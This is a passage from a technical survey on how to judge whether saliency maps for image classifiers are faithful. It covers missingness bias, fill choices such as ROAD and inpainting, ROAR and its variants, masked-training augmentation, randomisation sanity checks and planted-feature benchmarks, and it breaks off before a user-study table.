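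## How removing pixels disturbs the classifier, and the proposed repairs

Covering part of a photograph removes any evidence that part contained, and it also produces an out-of-distribution image, one unlike any in the classifier's training data. Either effect can lower the classifier's confidence, but only a drop caused by lost evidence helps to show whether a saliency map is faithful.

For a set of removed pixels $S$, one can write the fall in confidence as a sum:

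$$P_c(x) - P_c(x \setminus S) = E(S) + D(S)$$

Here $E(S)$ is the effect of the lost evidence, and $D(S)$ is the disturbance from the strange look of the image. A removal test measures only their sum. Suppose one map highlights a fish's head, and another highlights dots scattered over sand that the classifier ignores. Covering the head gives $E = 0.30$ and $D = 0.05$, for a total of 0.35, while covering the dots gives $E = 0$ and $D = 0.40$, for a total of 0.40. The map of the dots therefore looks more faithful after the first step of deletion. The ordering gap cancels the disturbance only if it depends on how many pixels are missing and not on which ones.

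### How classifiers respond to blacked-out images

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and had a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, classify them. It labelled a flatworm a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. Over many photographs, its labels shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias, because the network bases its answer on the pattern of black patches instead of what remains visible.

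Jain and colleagues also found that the network's labels changed quickly even when they blacked out the least salient patches first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the new labels were mostly unrelated to the original ones, as measured by distance in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. Lost evidence alone would not explain these results, since a classifier that had only lost some evidence would be more likely to pick something similar. A vision transformer did so when they removed patches from its input altogether, either still recognising the flatworm or calling it a sea slug.

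Explainers that work by covering parts of the image have the same problem. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight different fill colours. The regions it ranked highest with one colour agreed with those it ranked highest with another barely more than randomly chosen regions would. They then covered the top-ranked regions from four kinds of map: LIME's maps of the same ResNet, LIME's maps of a separately trained ResNet, LIME's maps of the transformer, and random maps. Covering these regions changed the first ResNet's labels at about the same rate for all four, so the test gave no evidence about which maps were more faithful.

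Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, found the same pattern with grey instead of black. The classifier gave about a fifth of the images that LIME greyed out while explaining 200 photographs one of three labels: jigsaw puzzle, maze, or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). In another photograph, the classifier's confidence in "freight car" fell from 0.832 to 0.391 when a grey patch covered part of the car, and to 0.003 when grey covered much of the background but left the car visible. Attributing the whole fall to lost evidence would imply that the background mattered more than the car.

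A natural control is to remove pixels at random and measure how far the output falls. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) adds this control to a comparison of explainers, and attributes the fall to the isolation of the remaining pixels and the loss of information. However, random removal doesn't measure the disturbance alone, because random pixels also contain some evidence and form a different pattern from the pixels that a map selects.

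### What the shape of the mask reveals

Masking can also make a classifier more accurate than the visible pixels alone would allow, because the outline of the masked area may indicate the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that must determine whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks pixels on the object's side. Blacking them out hides the object, but a black area on the left shows that the object was there. A classifier trained on such images can classify every one correctly with the object hidden, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the good map gets a bad score.

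Rong and colleagues make this precise with mutual information, $I(A;B)$, the amount that knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after masking and filling. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a classifier trained on the filled images can be. The first term on the right is the class information that the filled image adds once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the mask alone. The third is the class information that the mask adds once the filled image is known. If the fill is a fixed colour, anyone can identify the mask from the filled image, so the third term is zero and does not offset the second. If the fill hides the mask well enough, the last two terms nearly cancel.

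The effect is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network to sort CIFAR-10 images into their ten classes using only black-and-white masks derived from saliency maps. With masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. A second small network identified the pixels filled with a fixed value almost without error.

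A classifier has to learn what the shapes mean, so one would expect the largest effect when it trains on masked images. That includes training on images masked by its own maps, as in EDDA. But an ordinary classifier may also recognise a silhouette. Agarwal and Nguyen covered the bird in 1,000 photographs, using a segmentation network to find its outline, and tried several fills:

| What replaced the bird | Photographs still classified correctly |
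|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blurred copy of the bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Invented background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

The classifier was more accurate with the grey silhouettes than with the invented backgrounds, probably because the outline was still visible. Noise left the same outline but gave the lowest accuracy. It can't have removed more of the bird than the other fills, so it probably disturbed the classifier's use of the background. A single accuracy figure therefore combines the effects of the evidence left in the image, the information in the outline and the disturbance caused by the fill.

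### Changing the fill

The invented backgrounds in the table came from DeepFill, an inpainting neural network that fills a gap with content that fits its surroundings. Agarwal and Nguyen used it inside three explainers that work by altering the image. The classifier then assigned LIME's altered images to almost all classes about equally often. For occlusion, the average change in confidence when the sliding patch was outside the object fell from 0.09 to 0.04.

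The resulting maps did better in a deletion test on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. LIME's score improved from 0.136 to 0.117 and occlusion's from 0.200 to 0.177, where lower is better and random maps scored 0.208. The test removed pixels by setting them to zero, as did the original versions of both explainers, so the improvement can't come from using the same fill as the test.

Inpainting works less well when most of the image is missing. When DeepFill was given only a bird and had to fill in everything around it, it pasted feathers and beaks into the background. Inpainting is therefore better suited to the early steps of deletion than to insertion, which starts with almost no image. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) points out that a generated fill can also contain evidence for another class. Confidence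 in the original class then falls partly because of what the generator added.

Rong and colleagues chose a simpler fill for their test, ROAD (remove and debias). They estimate each missing pixel from its eight neighbours, giving each of the four direct neighbours a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one a weight of 1/12:

$$x_{\mathrm{missing}} = \tfrac{1}{6} \sum_{q \,\in\, \mathrm{direct}} x_q + \tfrac{1}{12} \sum_{q \,\in\, \mathrm{diagonal}} x_q$$

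If the direct neighbours of a missing pixel all have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, its new value is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Where neighbours are missing too, the equations depend on each other and must be solved together. Adding a little random noise then prevents a network from recognising the filled pixels as exact averages of their neighbours. This makes the mask much harder to detect, though not impossible.

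With a fixed fill colour, removing the most salient pixels first and removing the least salient first gave unrelated rankings of eight explainers on CIFAR-10, with a rank correlation of 0.01. With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.58. When Rong and colleagues retrained the network on images with a fixed fill, the smoothed version of Integrated Gradients was the worst of four versions when the most salient pixels were removed first and the best when the least salient were removed first. Information from the mask would have this effect because it keeps accuracy high in both orders, which counts against a map in the first and in its favour in the second. With the new fill, the smoothed version was the best in both orders.

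Agreement between the two orders does not prove that a ranking is correct, and some disagreement is legitimate, as in the example of the two fish and the water. Rong and colleagues accept this and say that perfect agreement might not be desirable. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues object in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that many explainers score pixels relative to a baseline, such as a black image, so a test that uses another fill no longer measures the effect those scores describe.

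A natural-looking fill can still disturb the classifier. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports a removal test with inpainting in which removing pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients made the output fall fastest at first, but then the curve levelled off. The survey links this to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a network fail. An explainer that finds the pixels to which the network is most sensitive may also find the ones whose replacement most disrupts its output, whatever evidence they contain.

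With a vision transformer, one can avoid the fill. A transformer takes an image as a set of patches, each labelled with its position, so one can leave some of them out. When Jain and colleagues did this, the predictions no longer drifted towards mazes and crossword puzzles, and removing patches in the order given by LIME's maps changed the predicted labels faster than removing them in random order. A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so one can't leave patches out.

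Blücher and colleagues change the score rather than the fill. They compared Integrated Gradients, the input gradient and LRP to show how much an explainer's rank depends on the fill and the removal order. When they filled gaps with pieces of random training images, Integrated Gradients ranked first if the most salient regions were removed first and last if the least salient were. When they used a diffusion model, which generates realistic images, the two rankings swapped.

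They then measure how a classifier responds to a fill by removing regions in random order and taking the area under the confidence curve, which they call the R-OMS score. When the score is low, deletion does little to distinguish a good map from a bad one, because confidence falls early even under random removal. When the score is high, least-salient-first removal does little to distinguish them, because confidence stays high for most maps. The choice of fill affected the R-OMS score the most, with an average interquartile range of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the classifier and 0.037 for the shape of the regions.

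Blücher and colleagues recommend combining both removal orders by measuring the area between their two curves. They call this the symmetric relevance gain, and it is the same as the ordering gap. It gave consistent rankings of explainers across 40 combinations of fill and other settings, which is a good reason to prefer it when comparing explainers on one classifier. It doesn't make scores from two classifiers comparable, as the example of the fragile and ordinary classifiers showed.

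### Retraining after the pixels are gone

Remove and retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, lets a classifier get used to masked images before anyone measures its accuracy. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute a saliency map of the original classifier for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the pixels in each image, starting with the most salient, by a constant value.
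3. Train a new classifier on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with larger shares.

If accuracy falls steeply, the map is supposed to have found the important pixels. The new classifier has trained on images with the same kind of gaps, so they are no longer out of distribution.

Cai and colleagues report that Hooker and colleagues found many popular explainers did no better than random removal. According to Brocki and Chung, the input gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did worse than random. Taken at face value, these results would mean that most saliency maps are no more useful than random numbers.

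The main reply is that ROAR measures how much information about the class is left in the data, which may differ from what the original classifier used. Take the classifier that recognises fish by the water. A faithful map highlights the water, so ROAR covers it. The new classifier then learns to recognise the fish themselves, so its accuracy stays high and the map scores poorly. Yet the map was right about the original classifier, which would have failed without the water. Brocki and Chung make this objection in general terms, and Cai and colleagues develop it. A trained classifier may not use every informative part of an image, so removing everything it relied on can leave useful information behind.

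Cai and colleagues add that negative scores can distort the result even when the map is correct. Suppose a patch of scales raises the class score for "fish" by 1 and for "snake" by 2. In a classifier with only these two classes, the patch lowers the confidence in "fish", so a correct map of that confidence gives the patch a negative score. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so the scales remain in the image until late. They are still informative about fish, and the new classifier can learn to use them.

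To test this explanation, Cai and colleagues used maps from Integrated Gradients to choose which 90% of the features to remove. When they ranked features by their absolute scores, the new classifier's accuracy was 6% below that for random removal. The maps had therefore identified informative features, but the order of removal had hidden this. When they kept the highest-scoring tenth and removed the rest, accuracy was over 20% higher than under ROAR.

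They recommend this second test, keep and retrain, because it requires only that the marked features be informative, not that the others be useless. However, the mask may reveal the class here too, which would raise the accuracy and make the map look better than it is. In the opposite order, the same effect lowered the score of the smoothed maps. Retraining also replaces the classifier that the map was supposed to explain. Cai and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting only the last layer of the original network. Using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, their version ran 100 times faster than keep and retrain.

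Rong and colleagues argue that a less visible fill makes retraining unnecessary. When the most salient pixels were removed first and replaced with a fixed colour, the rankings of explainers with and without retraining had a correlation of only 0.15. With their fill, the correlation was 0.84, and it was 0.94 when the least salient pixels were removed first. Evaluating one explainer on CIFAR-10 took 3,903 seconds with ROAR and 33 with ROAD. The close agreement suggests that most of the difference between the two kinds of test came from the fixed fill. But if ROAR measures information in the data, ROAD's agreement with a version of it is not in itself evidence that ROAD measures what the original classifier used.

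### Training on masked images beforehand

Another approach is to train one classifier on randomly masked images, then explain and test that same classifier. Jain and colleagues tried this by removing half of the patches at random during training. The ResNet's predicted labels then changed much less when patches were missing. Masked training made little difference to the transformer, which could already handle missing patches.

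A classifier can also become tolerant of masks as a side effect of its training. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks, one trained in the standard way and the other with elaborate data augmentation meant to improve accuracy. When they covered random regions with the average colour, only the second network still confidently predicted the correct class for heavily covered images. They conclude that it had learned to ignore patches of constant colour. Published scores for two networks may differ for this reason even if no one intended to make either network easier to explain.

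Brocki and Chung turned random masking into a deliberate preparation for removal tests, Feature Perturbation Augmentation. It alters the small batches of images that a network processes during training:

1. With probability $p$, select the batch for masking.
2. For a selected batch, choose a masking rate $p_1$ at random between 0 and $p_1^{\max}$.
3. Go through the pixels of every image in the batch and set each to zero with probability $p_1$.
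4. At some pixels, chosen with probability $p_2$, also place a square of zeros whose side is a random whole number from 1 to $s_{\max}$.

For Food101, a set of photographs of dishes, they used $p = 0.5$, $p_1^{\max} = 0.3$, $p_2 = 0.01$ and $s_{\max} = 10$. The procedure leaves about half the batches intact. In the others, it removes an average of 15% of the pixels individually, in addition to those under the squares. It never uses a saliency map.

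They then computed maps for the ordinary and the augmented network and measured the area between the two removal curves. This area is the ordering gap, computed with the class score instead of the confidence. In the table, a signed map distinguishes pixels that support the class from those that count against it, while an unsigned map keeps only the size of the effect.

| Map, Food101 | Ordinary network | Augmented network |
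|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient times input, signed | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| SmoothGrad times input, signed | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| Input gradient, unsigned | 15.5 | 24.8 |
| SmoothGrad, unsigned | 22.2 | 28.9 |
| Integrated Gradients, unsigned | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| Squared SmoothGrad, unsigned | 31.2 | 31.3 |

Augmentation that makes no use of explanations can therefore multiply a faithfulness score by almost six. The same score for signed Integrated Gradients rose from 15.9 to 61.8 on ImageNet and from 14.0 to 59.6 on CIFAR-10. Augmentation also changed the ranking of the maps. On Food101, squared SmoothGrad, which squares the gradients before averaging them, scored best on the ordinary network, but all three signed maps scored more than twice as high on the augmented one.

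Brocki and Chung interpret this as a fairer test, not as evidence of better maps. Their argument rests on removing the least salient pixels first. In a signed map, these pixels count most against the class, so the class score should rise. The score rose at first in the augmented network but fell immediately in the ordinary one, and they attribute the immediate fall to the disturbance from masking. Random removal produced no early rise in the augmented network, so the rise depends on the map's ordering of the pixels.

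With the augmented network, the gap between the curves grew by factors ranging from 1.0 for squared SmoothGrad to 7.6 for signed gradient times input. General tolerance to masks cannot be the whole explanation, because it should have widened the gap by about the same factor for every map. Brocki and Chung computed new maps for the augmented network, so both the map and the classifier changed. Random masking may have made the network's gradients more informative as well as making the test less disruptive. Scoring the ordinary network's maps on the augmented network would help to separate these two effects, since any increase over their original score could not come from better maps.

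The type of masking used in training also matters. Brocki and Chung trained another network with random erasing, an older augmentation that covers one rectangle per image. Its class scores fell immediately in the removal test, much like the ordinary network's. Preventing this early drop required training on scattered gaps like those in the test. This fits their view that familiarity with such gaps removes the disturbance, but it also means that a faithfulness score can depend on how closely the training masks resemble the test masks. They warn that random masking protects only against random disturbance, while a map may highlight exactly the pixels whose removal disturbs the network most. As an additional safeguard, they suggest adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause classification errors.

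The augmentation reduced accuracy on unmasked images from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food101, from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet, and from 93.0% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10. Applying this repair to a classifier already in use means replacing it, and the new saliency maps would describe the replacement, not the original classifier.

The in-domain single deletion score, a benchmark from 2024, matches training and testing more strictly. The classifier trains on images with one patch deleted. The test then deletes each patch in turn and computes the rank correlation between the drops in output and the saliency of the patches. Since the deletions don't depend on the image's content, the mask contains no information about the class. A rank correlation also ignores the size of the drops, so a classifier can't improve its score by reacting less to every deletion. However, the test doesn't measure the effect of deleting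 several patches together. If an image shows two fish and the classifier needs only one of them, deleting either one alone doesn't change the output, so the score treats both as unimportant.

F-Fidelity, also from 2024, allows larger deletions. It fine-tunes the classifier on randomly masked images, without using any explanation. The test then removes only a random part of the salient pixels, so that the masked areas remain similar to those used in fine-tuning. The fine-tuned classifier is used in place of the original, which is reasonable only if fine-tuning has not changed what the classifier relies on.

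Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, judged augmentation by whether it makes removal tests more consistent from image to image. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters from psychometrics. Each image acts as a rater, and its rating is the ranking of explainers that a faithfulness metric produces on it. Then

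$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement one would expect by chance. If the images disagree half as much as chance predicts, alpha is 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a value of 0 means that knowing the ranking on one image does not help to predict the ranking on another.

Gomez and Mouchère trained ResNet-50 networks on five datasets, adding a masked or blurred copy of each training image. Brocki and Chung chose masks at random, whereas Gomez and Mouchère covered or kept regions according to a rough saliency map, made by averaging the network's last feature maps. Their examples were therefore explanation-derived, and the masks could contain class information. They also trained some networks with focal loss, which discourages overconfidence by giving less weight to images that the network already classifies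 confidently.

Across eight metrics and twelve explainers, training on masked copies raised alpha by an average of 0.06, or by 0.07 when combined with focal loss. But a large gain in consistency on one metric can come with a loss on another, even with the same network and data. On a dataset of cars, masked copies and focal loss together raised alpha from 0.07 to 0.36 for the average drop in confidence after covering the salient regions, but lowered it from 0.61 to 0.50 for the average drop after covering the rest.

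Training with masked copies made the networks better at handling masks. On a dataset of birds, it raised accuracy on masked images from 44.1% to 57.2% but lowered accuracy on ordinary ones from 76.6% to 74.1%. A higher alpha means that fewer images are needed for a stable ranking of explainers, but the ranking can still be wrong. The same wrong explainer can rank first on every image, for example if one explainer's masks disturb the network more than the others' do.

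### Four fills on one breast MRI classifier

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen tested whether the choice of fill still changes the result. They used a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They either replaced salient patches with an extremely dark value, an extremely bright value or the darkest value in the scan, or excluded the patches from the transformer's computation, which is called attention masking. The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better. Grad-SAM and Gradient Attention Rollout combine gradients with the transformer's attention weights, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

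| Explainer | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Poolpol and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the ranking depends strongly on the fill. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM are the top two under every fill, and where they swap places, their confidence intervals overlap widely. Grad-SAM ranks above HiResCAM each time. GMAR, another explainer, scored within 0.004 of Grad-SAM under all four fills, so the order of those two matters little. The test set had only 116 scans and the classifier was right on 57% of them, which limits how finely one can rank the explainers.

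The ranking in the MRI study was much more stable than the one in Blücher and colleagues, where Integrated Gradients moved from first to last. One likely reason is that the two leading explainers in the MRI study were well ahead of the others under three of the fills, so only a large effect from changing the fill would have let another explainer overtake them. The studies also used different classifiers and explainers, and neither shows how often a change of fill reverses a ranking in general.

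The margin by which the maps outperformed a random ranking did depend on the fill. Grad-CAM's margin was 0.008 with black and 0.176 with attention masking. The classifier and the maps were the same in both tests, so the margin grew by a factor of 22 only because attention masking disturbed the classifier less. Training a classifier to tolerate black patches could widen the margin in the same way.

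## Tests in which the right explanation is known

In removal tests, researchers infer what a classifier uses from how its output changes when images are damaged. They can avoid this damage by designing experiments in which they know in advance what the saliency map should show. They can replace the classifier's learned weights with random numbers, which should change its maps. Or they can plant a feature in the training images, such as a small tag that gives away the class, and check whether the maps highlight it. Neither test gives a classifier a better score merely because it tolerates masks.

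### Random weights and shuffled labels

An edge detector marks the outlines in an image without using a classifier at all, yet its output can look much like a saliency map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, concluded from this that people cannot judge by eye whether a map depends on the classifier. They proposed a test with four steps:

1. Compute the map of an image for the trained network.
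2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer as well, and continue towards the input until no learned weights remain.
4. After each step, measure how similar the new map is to the original one.

In a separate test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. The paper measured the similarity between the two networks' maps by rank correlation and by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares corresponding patches of two images.

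The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it passes gradients back through each ReLU, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting maps by those of Grad-CAM. Their maps did not change however many layers were random, so an engineer who used them on a photograph of a bird would see a convincing map even if the network had learned nothing. With shuffled labels, the Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

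Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. On a photograph of a junco, the outline of the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the absolute scores still correlated with the original ones. Both explainers multiply by the pixel values, which stay the same when the weights change. But the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, so whether the explainers pass depends on whether the researcher keeps the signs. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), which reran the tests, supports the more favourable reading. It reports that every explainer that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights.

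Passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness. An explainer that returned new random noise each time, without using the classifier, would also pass because its maps would all differ.

### Does a failed test show that the explainer ignores the model?

A map may stay the same for reasons other than a defect in the explainer. In the standard set of handwritten digits, MNIST, the digit is the only thing in the image. An untrained network may respond mostly to the digit, and a trained network should use it, so a faithful explainer could highlight the digit for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the task therefore confounds the test, because it determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher explains. They propose averaging the difference between the maps over several tasks $t$ that could have produced the image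 $x$:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big( \Phi(f_t, x) - \Phi(f', x) \big) \Pr(t \mid x)$$

Here $f_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, $f'$ is an untrained one, and $\Phi$ is the explainer. If $\Lambda(x)$ is far from zero, the explainer's output depends on the model for at least one of the tasks.

Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which the two maps should differ. In one, they joined two small photographs, for example of an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. They fine-tuned a network on such pairs, and it reached about 77% accuracy. The input gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for this network, but they highlighted both photographs for an untrained one. Yona and Greenfeld got similar results with images of a digit next to a rectangle or circle, using one network that had learned to name the digit and another that had learned to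 name the shape.

Yona and Greenfeld thus refute the general claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. Their evidence is mostly example maps for two explainers, and the practical problem that the 2018 test exposed remains. On ordinary photographs with one centred object, a user of Guided Backpropagation still can't tell a trained network from a random one from its maps.

The similarity measure can also mislead. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point to a factor in the formula for SSIM. For corresponding patches of maps $A$ and $B$, it is

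$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the scores in each patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the expected covariance is zero. With variances of 0.04 and $C_2 = 0.0009$, the factor is then about 0.011, so the similarity is close to zero and the explainer gets an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, which gives gradient-based explainers an advantage over those with smoother maps.

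Binder and colleagues noticed the problem because two kinds of test gave conflicting results. When they covered salient regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with patches from a blurred copy, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the input gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The randomisation test, however, ranked the gradient-based maps above Guided Backpropagation. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that removal tests also have faults, so the conflict alone doesn't show which test is wrong.

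Their other argument is that randomising from the output down leaves the lower layers unchanged at first. If those layers don't respond to a patch of plain grass, no set of weights above them can make the network respond to it, so a faithful map leaves the grass dark before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron receives two groups with the same number of activations, and those in one group are at least ten times as strong as those in the other. Binder and colleagues prove that the chance of random weights giving the weaker group the larger positive contribution is at most about 3%.

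Randomising one layer of a network can leave its output almost unchanged. In a ResNet, for example, skip connections carry signals around the layer. Binder and colleagues randomised one of the last convolutional layers of a ResNet-34 and found that its class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones. A faithful map should then change little too, and a map that changed more would be less faithful. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test to check whether randomisation affects a map at all, but not to rank the explainers that pass.

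Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test. They randomised the layers starting from the input and averaged each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it with the original map. SSIM rose most for the gradient-based explainers, as one would expect if noise had made them look better on the test. But the largest difference between explainers fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore accounts for roughly a tenth of the difference.

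They also proposed a version that doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much the complexity of the map rises once every weight is random:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map for the random network, and $p_i$ is the share of pixels whose scores fall in the $i$-th bin of a histogram. If 90% of the original scores fall in one bin and 10% in another, the complexity is 0.33. If randomisation splits the scores evenly between the two bins, the complexity rises to 0.69 and the score is 1.13. Hedström and colleagues compared ten explainers on four combinations of network and dataset, and none was consistently the best.

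The complexity score avoids the bias of SSIM, but it ignores where the salient pixels are. If randomisation moved every highlight from the fish to the water without changing the histogram, the score would still be zero. More generally, randomisation tests compare a trained network with one that has learned nothing. They can expose an explainer that produces the same map for both, but they don't show that the trained network's map highlights the right pixels.

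### Making a classifier use a planted feature

A planted feature provides a known target, but only if the classifier really uses it. Researchers have several ways to make sure of this.

For BAM, a benchmark published in 2019, Yang and Kim pasted objects of ten kinds, such as dogs, into scenes of ten kinds, such as bamboo forests, in every combination. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene in the same images. Since every object appears equally often in every scene, knowing the object doesn't help to identify the scene. The object should therefore matter more to the object classifier than to the scene classifier, and a good map should give it a higher score for the object classifier. Yang and Kim found that some explainers were more prone than others to mark unimportant features as important. The design establishes only relative importance, since the scene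 classifier may still react to the dog, for instance because it covers part of the forest.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2022), Zhou and colleagues instead weaken the connection between the original images and their labels. They reassign some of the labels, then alter the images according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark or a blur. The classifier's accuracy then shows whether it uses the alteration. Suppose there are two equally common classes and coin flips replace the labels of 60% of the images. Without using the watermark, even a perfect classifier would be right on only the other 40% and half of the 60%, an accuracy of 70%. A classifier that reaches 95% on new images relabeled and watermarked in the same way must be using the watermark. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two networks, though it doesn't show that the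 classifier uses nothing else. Zhou and colleagues found that common explainers often failed to give the planted feature the importance it should have had.

FunnyBirds, which Hesse and colleagues published in 2023, uses computer-generated birds of 50 invented species that differ in five parts: beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The researchers can render the same bird without its beak and record how far the class score falls. For 24 combinations of network and explainer, they compared the fall for each part with the importance that the explanation gave it. This is a removal test, but the new image has no hole or grey patch, and the training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is not out of distribution. The true importance is therefore measured from the network's behaviour rather than assumed from what it must have learned. Redundant parts will still look unimportant,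 however, like the two fish.

A more direct check is to add the planted feature to new images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted signals that have no real connection to the task and gave away a single class, $j$. They take images that the classifier $f$ doesn't assign to class $j$, add the signal, and record how often the prediction changes to $j$:

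$$\text{spurious score} = \Pr\big( f(x + \text{signal}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j \big)$$

A classifier counted as reliant on the signal if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if the score was below 0.1 for every class and signal. A high score shows that the signal can override the rest of the image. But the classifier may still use the rest when the signal is present, so a map that also highlights other areas isn't necessarily wrong.

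### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether an engineer could discover such a shortcut without already suspecting it. In one task, a network estimated a child's age group from a hand X-ray. They added a hospital tag to the training images of children before puberty, so the network could recognise that group by the tag. In other experiments they added stripes or blurred the background. They also used knee X-rays and dog photographs.

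The table shows how closely the maps of tagged images resembled a reference map that highlights only the tag, as measured by SSIM. Two unrelated images have an SSIM close to zero. A high value is better for the classifier that relies on the tag, but is a false alarm for the normal classifier.

| Explainer | Hand X-rays, relies on tag | Hand X-rays, normal | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
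| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four explainers highlighted the tag when the classifier used it, but they also tended to highlight it when the classifier did not, so a highlighted tag does not show that the classifier used it. On the dog photographs, the input gradient was closer to the reference map for the normal classifier than for the one that relied on the tag.

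Guided Backpropagation scored highest in every column, although it had failed the randomisation tests of 2018. Any method that marks edges will highlight a sharp tag on a dark X-ray, so an explainer can do well on a planted feature without depending much on what the network learned. Detecting this requires the scores for the normal classifier. On hand X-rays, the difference in score between the two classifiers was 0.20 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.21 for Integrated Gradients, so the two explainers are about equally good by this comparison.

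A classifier's reliance on the blurred background was harder to detect. Adebayo and colleagues found that none of the explainers reliably showed it, even when the researchers knew what to look for. They report that Zhou and colleagues also found saliency maps ineffective for alterations of this kind, which people do not see as a distinct object.

To simulate an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag, they compared the two classifiers' maps on images without it. On hand X-rays, the similarity (SSIM) was 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other explainers. They conclude that the maps give no clear warning. This follows directly for Guided Backpropagation, since its maps look alike. The lower values are harder to interpret, because noise alone reduces SSIM. One would need to know how similar the maps of two normal classifiers are, and whether the differences point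 towards a tag that is not in the picture.

A study with 200 participants tested this more realistically. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and some of them received a warning about possible spurious signals. Besides SmoothGrad, the study included a list of the most influential training images and TCAV, a method that measures how much a classifier depends on a concept the user has defined. The medians were:

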